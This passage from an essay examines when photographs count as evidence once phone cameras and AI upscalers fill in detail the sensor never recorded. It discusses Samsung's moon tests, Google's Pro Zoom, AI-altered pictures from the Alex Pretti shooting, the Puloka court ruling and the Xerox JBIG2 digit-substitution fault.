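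Cohen and Meskin's explanation of why photographs count as evidence is more useful here. A photograph carries information about how things look even when the viewer has no idea where those things are. For it to count as evidence, people must also recognise it as a photograph and believe that photographs in general carry such information. A painted portrait can be just as accurate, but viewers class it with paintings, which they know may be inaccurate. Cohen and Meskin stress that these beliefs depend on history and could have been different. They accept, for example, that birdwatchers can reasonably treat the drawings in a bird guide as evidence.

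If they are right, learned processing can reduce the information photographs carry without reducing people's trust in them, because the pictures still look like photographs. *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, their reply to criticism from Cavedon-Taylor, argues that a source people can recognise as truthful is more valuable than an ambiguous one. Photographs are an ambiguous source if some get their details from the sensor, others get them from a model, and nobody can tell which is which. On this account, it would help if heavily processed pictures became a recognisable type, as bird illustrations are, and people learned what to trust them for.

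### Microscopes and agreement between instruments

Philosophers of science had a parallel dispute about instruments. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen called something observable if people could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable in this sense because an astronaut who went there could see them, but a particle in a cloud chamber is not, because people see only the trail of droplets it leaves. Van Fraassen held that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Grover Maxwell had already argued in 1962 that looking through a window shades into looking through spectacles and then a microscope, with no natural place to draw a line. Van Fraassen replied that a vague line can still have clear cases on both sides.

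His line shows where people can check a learned prior by eye. Somebody can walk up to a number plate, and a surgeon can look at a tumour. Nobody can see a virus with the naked eye, so researchers have to compare the picture with results from other instruments or with theory. The line does not separate learned from fixed processing, because a number plate is observable however bad the picture of it is.

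Ian Hacking thought that comparing images from different kinds of instrument could provide very good evidence that a feature is real. In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), he discussed small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope and might have been a product of the instrument. Researchers placed the platelets on a grid with labelled squares and looked again with a fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics. The dots were in the same places. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence for two unrelated processes to produce the same false pattern.

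In the witness formula, Hacking's two microscopes have an r close to zero. A shared model could raise r even though the microscopes use different physics. If both makers trained their software on the same cell images, both microscopes could add the same false dot. Van Fraassen made a related objection in 1985, long before learned processing was common. He argued that researchers adjust their instruments and throw out features that do not persist, so it is not very surprising that the features they keep agree.

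This objection and its learned version are both weaker against the dots than they look. A prior can supply what is typical of platelets, but not which squares of this grid contain dots. If two instruments agree on an arrangement that nobody could have predicted, the arrangement almost certainly came from the specimen. Agreement on something typical is much weaker evidence, because the shared training could explain it. An investigator with two processed pictures of a car would therefore learn more from a matching scratch in an odd place than from a matching 8.

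Hacking also argued that people come to trust a microscope partly by intervening, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and watching the cell change. Phone users can similarly cover part of an object or move a lamp, then check whether the picture changes as it should. This directly tests whether the picture depends on the scene in the way Walton described, but only for the changes somebody tries and only while the scene is still there.

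### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, considers public debate rather than a single viewer, and argues that recordings support people's trust in one another's word. Sometimes they correct a false statement directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, in her view, people speak more carefully about public events because somebody might have recorded those events.

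Rini argues that recordings can settle a dispute between two people's accounts because they provide perceptual evidence, which normally outweighs somebody's word. Her main fear about deepfakes is that people will stop trusting recordings of any kind. A recording would then be only as good as the reputation of whoever made it, and could no longer settle such disputes.

Learned processing raises a different problem, because a genuine recording from an honest owner can still contain a false detail. The Nixon tape would probably have remained convincing, since the gist of a conversation does not depend on one syllable. A false detail could matter more in another of Rini's cases. In 2018 a Japanese finance ministry official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, and the public was not convinced.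 If the recorder's software had reconstructed unclear speech, he could have more credibly denied saying one particular word. The recording would still have been good evidence that the conversation took place and of what it was about.

A second recording would also be weaker support for the first. Rini points out that a second recording that agrees with a doubted one is normally strong support, and she worries that deepfake software will let liars produce one on demand. Learned processing can put matching errors in two honest bystanders' recordings if they use the same model of phone.

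Rini considers the objection that people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, yet still broadly trust each other's word. One of her replies is that video is more gripping than still pictures. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks she misdescribes why people trust recordings. He draws on Dominic Lopes, who argues that news and forensic photographs remain trustworthy because those professions punish manipulation. He also draws on Sandy Goldberg, who holds that a person reading a thermometer relies on everyone who designs, operates and maintains thermometers. If recordings work the same way, their value depends on whether people enforce the right norms, and a deceptive deepfake breaches those norms. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also looks to institutional rather than digital safeguards.

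This seems the best account of what a learned camera requires, but newsroom rules apply only to photographers and editors, and the camera's model processes the picture before either of them sees it. A photographer could obey every rule and still file a picture with a false 8 in it. The norms would also have to cover camera makers, including what they train on and what they disclose. Goldberg thinks users are entitled to hold makers to such norms, though that is hard to do while the processing is a trade secret.

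In a separate reply to Rini, Magnus argues that a viewer may need someone's word that an image is a genuine photograph, but once she has it, she doesn't need anyone's word for what the image shows. With a learned camera, she also needs assurance that the model's prior suits the particular scene. The photographer usually can't give that assurance, and the camera's maker can give it only for scenes in general.

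Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may not need one privileged kind of evidence to keep testimony honest, because they can check many fallible sources against one another. This is plausible if the sources go wrong for different reasons. Ten witnesses who each consult a phone picture before speaking may make fewer independent errors than two who looked at the river.

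## Phone cameras

A phone picture can start as a burst of frames. Samsung's *Enhanced zoom and Nightography on Galaxy devices* describes a night mode that takes a series of images, drops the blurry or grainy ones and combines the rest. The software first has to line the frames up, because the photographer's hand moved between them. It typically searches, patch by patch, for the shift that makes two frames match best, then averages the matching patches. Random noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging nine frames cuts it to about a third. If a car drives through the scene during the burst, the patches there won't match, and the software has to leave some of them out to avoid a ghostly double of the car.

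Small hand movements can also add real detail. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* says that Super Zoom uses the hand's natural movement to gather more detail than one shot could. A tiny shift moves the scene by a fraction of a pixel on the sensor, so the cells measure points that fell between them in the previous frame. A point that lay under a red filter may now lie under a green one. These extra measurements shrink the null space, but they can't restore detail that the lens had already blurred away.

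Merging can therefore work from the captured frames alone. It is harder to know whether a particular phone merges frames this way. Google says its zoom up to 30x already uses machine learning, but does not say for which steps.

A picture made only of captured pixels can show something that never happened. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes Auto Best Take, which searches up to 150 frames of a group for one in which everyone looks right. If no single frame works, the phone blends several, so the picture may combine real expressions that people made at different moments.

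Training data affects a photo through the model that recognises what is in the scene. The model marks out regions such as a face or the sky, and the software adjusts each one differently. Samsung (2023) says that its phones darken the background when photographing the moon, so an early evening sky looks darker than it was. The adjustment only rescales captured values, but the model's labels determine where it is applied, so a wrong label leads to a wrong adjustment.

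Sharpening comes near the end of processing. A fixed rule exaggerates edges the sensor recorded by raising the contrast across them. A learned model can also add texture that usually accompanies such edges. Both methods make a picture look sharper, and their results are hard to tell apart on a phone screen.

### The Samsung moon test

Samsung introduced 100x zoom with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020 and promoted its phones' pictures of the moon. *A Noise Free Moon* (Treccani, 2024) describes a 2023 video advertisement with a sharp, detailed moon and the words "epic nights are coming". Some owners doubted that such a small lens could produce these pictures. The doubt is hard to settle by photographing the real moon, because a crater in the picture matches one on the moon whether the lens captured it or the software added it.

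On 10 March 2023, the Reddit user ibreakphotos posted a test that avoided this problem. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), the user downloaded a high-resolution picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights, which turns the brightest areas a uniform white, and then blurred it. The user enlarged the picture on a monitor, turned off the room lights and photographed the screen from a distance with a Galaxy phone. The photograph showed crisp surface detail that was not on the screen, so merging frames could not have recovered it.

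An obvious control is to turn off Scene Optimizer, the feature responsible, which recognises common subjects and adjusts the picture to suit them. Trusted Reviews' *Those lovely Samsung phone moon photos derided as ‘AI fakes’* reported that with it off, the phone produces an ordinary blurry moon. In an update to the Reddit post, ibreakphotos put two blurred moons side by side on the screen, and the phone added detail to only one. This is a better control because both moons had the same screen, light and exposure, so the added detail did not come from a general improvement in the picture.

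Another follow-up test used a blurred moon with a plain grey square added. The Verge's *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy* reported that the software gave the square a moon-like texture. This is the most worrying of the results for anyone who wants to use a photograph as a check, because the phone made the one thing that did not belong on that moon look more like its surroundings.

Samsung replied that it does not overlay any image on the photo, and on 15 March it published an account in English of how the process works. At 25x or above, the camera merges more than ten frames. A model trained on pictures of the moon, from full to crescent, finds the moon and marks the area it occupies. The camera sets the brightness and steadies the view, and after the merge a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine" removes the remaining noise and enhances the detail. Samsung says the recognition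 fails if clouds cover the moon or the picture shows the far side, which is not visible from Earth.

Samsung did not explain where the enhanced detail comes from. The Verge noted that a flow chart describes the engine as a neural network and includes a "Reference with high resolution", so Samsung probably trained the network by comparing its output with sharp pictures of the moon. If so, Samsung's denial that the phone pastes in a photograph of the moon is accurate but irrelevant, because the network's trained numbers can hold much of the same information. Android Authority's *Do Galaxy phones take fake Moon photos?* (2023) objected to the word "enhancement" because the phone seemed to be generating craters that the camera could not detect.

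Other testers had mixed results. In Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*, Sean Riley reported that he and more than half a dozen colleagues tried the same blurred image and got, at best, a slightly less blurry moon. He suggested that the software version, the light in the room, the amount of blur or the monitor might explain the difference. The tester in PhoneArena's *Concluded* also failed at 20x, getting a picture that looked less like the moon than the blurred original. He then moved back into the hallway, tried again at what he thought was 50x, and got a full moon with craters.

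PhoneArena's failure at 20x fits Samsung's account, since the merging starts at 25x. Laptop Mag's failures may have a similar cause, though Riley did not give his zoom level. These failures do little to undermine the original result, because one success is enough to show that a phone can add the detail. A failure may only mean that something in the set-up did not trigger the feature, so outsiders who don't know what triggers it can easily conclude that it doesn't exist.

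Samsung ended its explanation by promising to reduce "any potential confusion" between photographing the real moon and photographing an image of it. A phone that could distinguish a monitor from the sky would pass the Reddit test while still processing the real moon as before, so the change would mainly make the processing harder for outsiders to detect. Samsung repeated the explanation and the promise on a support page updated in April 2024.

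The Verge also published a defence of the phones, arguing that Samsung "isn’t putting the Eiffel Tower or little green men in the picture" but is making an educated guess. The guess will nearly always be right about the moon, but the evidence for it comes from old pictures, not from the night the photo was taken. PhoneArena's writer thought Samsung had nothing to apologise for, but he made much the same point when he asked how special a picture could be if every other owner of the phone could take it.

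PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* also reported a second Reddit user's photograph of a distant building, in which gibberish resembling Korean or Chinese characters had replaced many of the windows. A picture taken in brighter light had fewer of these shapes. Nobody established which camera settings were on, so this is much weaker evidence than the moon test, but it does suggest that software can add false details to a building that wasn't in its training data.

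### Pro Res Zoom

Google began selling phones that do this kind of guessing in August 2025, when it released the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL with Pro Res Zoom, now called Pro Zoom. The telephoto lens magnifies 5 times. From 5x to 30x, the phone crops the image and merges frames. Beyond 30x, up to 100x, a diffusion model rebuilds the picture. Google's page on the newer Pixel 11 Pro calls 30x "the optical range", which is misleading because all zoom past 5x depends on software.

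Zooming from 5x to 100x keeps only a twentieth of the frame's width and a twentieth of its height. This leaves about 120,000 of the telephoto camera's 48 million pixels, enough for a picture of roughly 400 by 300, and each pixel measured only one colour. A great many realistic scenes could have produced the same measurements.

The diffusion model has to output one of them. It starts from the noisy crop instead of pure noise and takes a single step rather than many, so it can run on the phone in seconds. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the model uses "the few details that are there, like shapes and colors" and fills in the rest, including details the sensor "couldn't physically capture".

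Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) demonstrated the risk with a different diffusion model. The writer enlarged the same low-resolution picture of a person in eight separate runs with identical settings and got eight slightly different people, whose eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and face shapes varied. A phone's owner sees only one such result. The article also warned that the worse the input is, the more likely the model is to reinvent whole details or objects.

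Google treats people differently for this reason. It told reporters before the launch that the phone applies special tuning when it detects a person, to prevent "inaccurate representation", and Android Authority says the enhancement is switched off in such cases. The safeguard depends on the phone detecting the person, which is probably sometimes difficult at 100x. Google's *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom* nevertheless recommends the zoom for school plays and concerts, where the subjects are mostly people.

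Google's advice on other subjects has also varied. It told reporters that wildlife works best at about 30x to 60x, and Android Authority suggested that fur is hard to fake convincingly. But Google's sample page shows a deer at 100x.

The phone keeps the picture from before the diffusion step alongside the finished one, and marks the finished file as AI-enhanced. This is an advantage over Samsung's moon pictures, because the owner can compare the two versions and see what the model added. But the earlier version has already been through the phone's other processing, some of which may use machine learning, so it is not raw data. Someone who receives only the finished picture can't make the comparison.

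In early tests, the model was reliable on some details and poor on others. In Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), a stain on a distant hotel kept its shape and colour after enhancement, which is encouraging because a model biased toward clean walls might have removed it. But enhancement warped a digital billboard's Pepsi logo, which was more or less correct in the unenhanced picture. PhoneArena pointed out botched details in an early 100x picture of game packs on a store shelf. AppleInsider reproduced pictures by the writer John Scalzi in which strawberries looked convincing but the words on three wooden signs were unreadable.

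Testers disagreed about how accurately the Pixel showed the moon. Android Authority's tester thought its image matched the pattern he had seen in the sky. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared the Pixel's image with the view through a telescope and found the craters convincing but not entirely accurate. The telescope is a better standard than memory, since few people can remember the moon's craters.

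### Phones in 2026

Google's announcement *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) said that the Pixel 11 Pro would extend the zoom to 120x, with a footnote that "results may vary". The new telephoto sensor gathers 30% more light, which gives the model better readings to start from. At full zoom, though, the crop is tighter than before and uses about 83,000 of the sensor's 48 million pixels. The cheaper Pixel 11 stops at 30x.

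For *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) tested the phone in Delhi for a week. From across a large park he could barely make out the sign on a small stone building, but he could read it in the zoomed picture, even below 120x. The same picture showed a faint pattern in the doorway's window panes that wasn't there when he looked at the panes more closely. In dim light the phone did much worse, turning the text on a can across the room and on a distant road sign into gibberish.

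The gibberish is less dangerous than the pattern in the glass because anyone can see that it's wrong. For the same reason, it hardly counts as a hallucination under the FDA researchers' definition. The pattern does count, because it looks like something a window might have. Bhutani discovered the error only because he could check the doorway himself. People mostly use a long zoom for things they can't walk up to, so they usually can't make that check.

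PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the phone turns text that is too small into nonsense shapes, and that it enhances animals and objects but not people. Setting aside "ethical questions", the reviewer called the results usable for social media.

Many owners did not know that the phone was generating detail. *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reports that after a partial lunar eclipse in late August, owners posted crisp pictures of it online as proof of how good the camera was, and other users mocked them. One person shared a Pixel 10 Pro photo from before and after processing, which had turned a poor original into a professional-looking picture. The two versions show how much the model changed, but not which of the new details were wrong. Google had described the feature publicly for a year and its phones label the files, but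 this was evidently not enough to inform these owners.

Other makers have taken a similar approach, though there is less evidence about their newest phones. PetaPixel's reviewer wrote that Samsung is pushing "hard and heavy" towards generative AI in the S26 Ultra's camera app. He recommended the Xiaomi 17 Ultra to people who care most about photography, but didn't describe how its zoom works. Among slightly older Chinese phones, the OnePlus 13 and the OPPO Find X8 series use OPPO's AI Telescope Zoom, which Android Authority says also fills in missing detail at long range. Xiaomi and Vivo have offered separate "Supermoon" modes for years. In 2019, a user of the Chinese site Weibo claimed that Huawei's P30 Pro was fabricating the moon in its photos, after a test much like the one on Reddit.

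iPhones use machine learning to smooth noise and combine exposures, so their pictures depend partly on training data, according to a 2025 article in AppleInsider, an outlet devoted to Apple's products. In the same article, AppleInsider claimed that Apple's algorithms "only work with data the camera actually captures". The claim is more defensible if it is narrowed to say that Apple does not generate new detail for distant objects. That is still an important difference from Pro Zoom, although it comes from AppleInsider and not from Apple.

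### What the makers think a photograph is for

Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera product at Google, told WBUR that "a picture is a piece of communication". He said that he remembers the joy of a family holiday morning, not the coffee mug on the windowsill, so removing the mug from the photograph makes it match his memory better. His colleague Michael Specht makes a more limited argument about low-light pictures, that AI can restore what the photographer saw. Specht wants to correct a fault of the sensor, not remove an object that was there.

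Allison Johnson, who reviews phones for The Verge, answered on the same programme with examples from her own family pictures. She doesn't mind cleaning up her three-year-old's nose. But if she removes all the other tourists from a picture of a waterfall in Iceland, it "looks like the rapture happened", and the picture no longer reminds her how the day felt. Her objection holds even on Reynolds's terms, because people often don't know at the time which details they will later want to remember, and the mug might matter to somebody in twenty years.

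Google's advertising for Pro Zoom goes beyond recreating what people remember, since nobody remembers detail that was too far away to see. The company's store page says the feature is no longer just about enhancing photographs but about "intelligently creating them". Elsewhere Google presents the zoom as a way to get a closer look at distant wildlife or the carving on a building. These two descriptions are in tension. Bhutani found the phone useful for picking out a floral carving on a 500-year-old step well, and said he could see himself using it to spot details he would otherwise miss. The zoom only serves that purpose if the carving in the image matches the one on the well.

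Apple's position, at least as AppleInsider presents it, is closest to treating a photograph as a record, with "realism and accuracy" as the guiding principle. The iPhone 18 Pro's Reference mode fits this view, but it is optional, so a person has to decide before taking a picture that it might someday be evidence.

Android Authority's two reviewers did not object to generated detail in personal pictures. One keeps a journal and wants his photographs to look as good as possible, but he would not want an AI-enhanced picture of a basketball player's winning shot. He also asked how an ordinary user could know which parts of a picture the AI had changed. The other was more concerned about where the practice would stop, and wrote that a phone able to invent detail at 30x zoom might later do so at 10x. Google sets this threshold in software, so an update could lower it, and owners would probably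 be pleased to get sharper 10x pictures.

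## Sharpening and compression after the picture is taken

Enhancing a picture after it is taken starts from the finished image, rather than from the sensor readings a phone uses when it sharpens a picture during capture. That image may already have been through noise removal, compression and several rounds of copying. Anyone with a copy can enhance it, including people who were not at the scene.

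The most common kind of enhancement is upscaling, which gives a picture more pixels. If a picture becomes four times as wide and four times as tall, it has sixteen pixels for each original one. A fixed rule calculates the values of these pixels from nearby pixels in the original. The simplest rule copies the nearest pixel, which produces visible blocks. Bicubic interpolation, a more elaborate rule, fits smooth curves through the surrounding pixels, which produces blur. Neither rule can add details, such as an eyelash, that the original picture doesn't show.

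A learned upscaler can add details that the camera did not record. Its developers typically shrink and blur sharp pictures and train a network to restore them, so it fills in the details that usually went with similar blurry patches in the training pictures.

A camera maker knows the forward model because it chose the lens and the sensor. But someone who upscales a screenshot of a compressed video usually doesn't know what blurred it, so they can't easily test whether the sharp version would have produced the blurred one. Many people now use general image generators for this job. These redraw the picture from the old one and a typed request such as "enhance", typically without any such test.

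### Faces, hands and held objects

A famous failure came from software that did run the test. *PULSE* (2020), by researchers at Duke University, used an existing network that could draw realistic faces. The software searched the faces this network could produce until it found one that matched the small picture when shrunk. It could enlarge a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each original pixel with 4,096 new ones.

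In June 2020 a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. The software was designed only to find a realistic face that roughly matched the small picture, and this one did. The researchers acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others. They also stressed that it generated imaginary people and could not identify anyone. Researchers had long called this kind of work "face hallucination", a term used in the title of a 2014 survey that the PULSE paper cites.

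Faces are difficult because people tell one another apart by small differences, such as the shape of an eyelid, which can be narrower than a pixel in a small picture. The model has still learned what faces generally look like, so it can draw a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the scene. General patterns help less with hands, because fingers bend and overlap in so many ways that their number doesn't determine where they go.

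A held object is even harder to sharpen correctly, because the rest of the picture gives few clues to what it is. A dark smudge in a fist could be a phone, a wallet or a pistol. The model will tend to draw whatever similar smudges turned out to be in its training pictures, and when armed officers are in the scene, that could well be a gun.

### Three altered pictures from 2026

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and by the next day a sharp still was circulating that showed Pretti on his knees with a gun pointed at his head.

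Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, traced the still for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. People had already brightened or sharpened many copies of the footage, so she looked for one that seemed untouched and found one in a post by Drop Site News. She enlarged the dark, blurry frame at 1 minute and 3 seconds into that video and laid the sharp picture over it.

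The general shapes matched, but in the picture an agent kneeling beside Pretti was missing his head and both hands. Another agent's hand appeared where the head should have been, detailed enough to show a wedding ring. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) adds that the sole of a boot had become something like a jagged rock and that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, told Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, that the picture also showed a road surface of granular asphalt where the videos show dirt and snow.

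The most important detail was the object in Pretti's right hand, which was his phone. It is indistinct in the original frame, but in the sharpened version it resembles a handgun, and some people shared the picture as proof that he had been armed. Other videos show him with the phone before agents tackled him, and then an agent taking his pistol from its holster. Officials disagreed about whether he had threatened anyone with that pistol. The Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, reportedly said he had been "brandishing" a gun, while local authorities said that agents shot him after they had taken it away.

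People on both sides used the picture. A retired general, Raymond Thomas, posted it in reply to statements by Trump administration officials. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula. Both men overlooked the fact that an agent in the picture had no head, so obvious mistakes are a poor safeguard against being misled. Such mistakes may also disappear as the tools improve. A better upscaler would have shown the agent's head but might still have turned the phone into a gun.

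CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) describes how, after the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of the pistol, some users ran blurry footage through AI tools to find a match. This is a bad test, because the tool may have made a smudge look like the pistol when sharpening it.

The other two pictures come from the war with Iran. AFP's fact-checkers examined both in a report that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried in March 2026. One shows a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. Several news outlets published it, although the pilot seems to have only four fingers on each hand. AFP found that the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark for pictures made with Google's AI.

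Other evidence supported the picture. A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and there were reports that day that Kuwait had shot down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP then found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram, which matched the sharp one exactly except that it was blurry and had none of the detail in the pilot's face. Verification tools classed the blurry copy as real, so the sharp one was probably made from it. The pilot was real, but the face in the sharp copy is not a reliable way to identify him.

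The third picture shows a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq, which Iranian strikes had targeted on 1 March. It also contains Google's watermark. According to AFP, the original shows the same scene with duller colours and a far smaller fire and column of smoke. AFP did not explain how it had found the original.

The error in the Erbil picture is different from the pilot's fingers because the software changed something the camera had recorded, whether or not the user asked for that. Even a blurry photograph records roughly how big a fire is, so missing detail can't explain the change. Anyone who shrank the altered picture and put it beside the original would see the difference. The same comparison might not reveal a false finger, and it almost certainly wouldn't reveal the wedding ring.

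In all three cases, the checkers needed the original to work out what had changed. A watermark can show that a tool processed a file, but not whether the tool invented the whole scene or redrew one hand.

### Whether enhancement helps to match faces

Some experiments suggest that enhancement makes faces easier to identify, at least for software. *Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models for Enhanced Face Super-Resolution* (2024) tested a face-recognition program on small pictures of celebrities. The program's first choice was the right person 27.0% of the time. This rose to 45.6% when an older diffusion method enlarged the pictures first, and to 52.8% with the paper's own diffusion model.

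The enlarged pictures can't hold more information about the person than the small ones the researchers fed into the model. Upscaling probably helped because the recognition program had learned from sharp faces and made poor use of small ones, and the upscaler put the information into a form it could handle. This is useful for drawing up a list of people to look into, but it is a weak basis for an accusation because the program's first choice was still wrong in 47% of cases.

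*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) uses real surveillance footage instead of images of celebrities, and shows five faces before and after enhancement. In three of them, the software's match changed from the wrong person to the right one. In the other two, a correct match became closer. Five successes chosen for an illustration don't show how often enhancement turns a correct match into a wrong one, which a suspect would want to know.

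Upscaling can also make a face look better without making it look more like the right person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that tuning an upscaler for the usual image-quality scores can distort identity, and reports that rival methods mostly went wrong around the eyes. In *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026), researchers enlarged very poor face images of about 32 by 32 pixels. Two established methods left them largely blurry, while a third, VQFR, added finer detail without regard to the person's identity or even gender. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so their judgement of competitors needs some caution, but the trade-off between realism and accuracy would predict this pattern.

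In all of these tests, either software did the matching or researchers inspected a few pictures by eye. *Enhancing CCTV* (Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) tested human matchers with a much simpler kind of enhancement, averaging several pictures of the same person. People matched faces less accurately when the pictures were pixelated, and averaging the pixelated pictures restored their accuracy. Averaging clear pictures did not improve accuracy.

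That result supports combining several pictures by a fixed rule, much as a phone merges a burst of frames. It doesn't support running a single frame through a learned upscaler, which adds detail learned from other people's faces. An investigator with a few seconds of video would probably do better to combine the frames than to sharpen the best one, if she is sure they all show the same person.

The worst case is a face that the camera never recorded. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, people asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to remove the agent's mask. It drew a different person, and the picture led many people to misidentify the agent. In response, *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) tested on a large scale whether faces from commercial unmasking tools match the real ones, and reached the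 conclusion in its title. This is hardly surprising, because a mask hides the whole lower face from the camera and the tool has to make it up.

### Enhanced video in court

The leading US ruling on enhanced video is *State of Washington v. Puloka*, from March 2024. Resch describes the case in detail in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers. Joshua Puloka was on trial for killing three people. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the video was blurred and low-resolution. The defence wanted to show the jury a sharper version, which its expert had made with Topaz Video AI and an ordinary editing program.

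The expert was a filmmaker with no forensic training. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he did not know which videos the model was trained on or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had both added and removed information. Topaz Labs itself strongly advises against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

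Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the defence's enhanced video. Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, under which a new technique needs general acceptance among the relevant scientists. The judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, not the video producers who use such tools every day. The analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He also found that the video failed the state's requirement for reliable expert evidence, and that the risk of confusing the jury and of a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked substantially outweighed any value the video had. He wrote that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Gizmodo reported that he also worried the video would muddle eyewitness testimony, and a vivid picture can affect what a witness remembers. The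 jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka, who received a life sentence.

The factor of 16 is the least convincing part of the case against the video. Forensic analysts accept bicubic interpolation, which would also have created about 15 of every 16 pixels at the same enlargement. The source of the new values matters more, and interpolation calculates them from the recorded pixels with a formula that the other side can run. Lack of reproducibility is a better objection, but a developer could meet it by using the same random numbers on every run, and the tool would then produce the same false detail each time. Even after that change, the objection that nobody had tested the tool on footage where the truth was known would still apply.

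Resch found no published US decision that approves generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. But *Puloka* is a trial-court ruling, which other courts don't have to follow, and it was based partly on an expert's poor preparation. Federal rules admit a duplicate almost as freely as an original if it "accurately reproduces the original". Resch also argues that a generative upscale does not, so in future cases whoever offers one would have to defend the method.

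Attempts to write specific federal rules have stalled. The main proposal, Rule 707, would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party presents without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the system. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to go ahead for the time being. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would also require fair notice to the other side.

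Rule 707 may not help much with enhanced pictures. *Puloka* involved an expert, so such a rule would not have applied, and the existing rules kept the video out. Cases are harder when nobody calls an expert because the enhanced picture looks like a photograph. The revised draft covers these cases only where the output "would be subject to Rule 702", the rule on expert opinion, if a witness had testified to it, and a court might not regard a picture as an opinion. The draft also defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a phone's noise removal. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected to the first version for a similar reason, fearing that it would cover ordinary surveillance footage.

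Furman's committee has a second draft rule in reserve, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The words "in part" could cover an enhanced frame, but authenticity is an awkward test for one. The Pretti still, for example, came from a real video of the event, and the problem was the object in his hand.

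The committee heard from technology experts on both drafts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software, and the committee appears split. One reason for the delay is that judges rarely report the problem. Only 15 of the 931 who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, as N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* also notes. The figure is a poor guide to enhancement, because judges can't report software sharpening they don't know about. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the whole project.

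### Compression that substitutes content

Compression is supposed only to make a file smaller, whereas enhancement is meant to change the picture. Most people never think of compression as altering what a document or photograph shows.

In the summer of 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine and found that it had changed the numbers. Three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres in the scan. The digits were crisp and well aligned, and the error was noticed only because one room was plainly larger than another with the same label. In other documents he found a 6 changed to an 8.

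The machine used a compression method called JBIG2, which doesn't read the text. It saves space by finding small patches of the page that resemble each other, storing one, and pasting it wherever a similar patch occurred. This is harmless if both patches show a 6. But if the software accepts too loose a resemblance, it can replace a small or faint 6 with a clear image of an 8.

Xerox first pointed out that its documentation warned of character substitution at the lowest quality setting. Kriesel showed that the errors also occurred at higher settings, and the company acknowledged a software fault and issued a patch. By then the fault had been in its machines for about eight years, and many offices throw away paper originals after scanning them.

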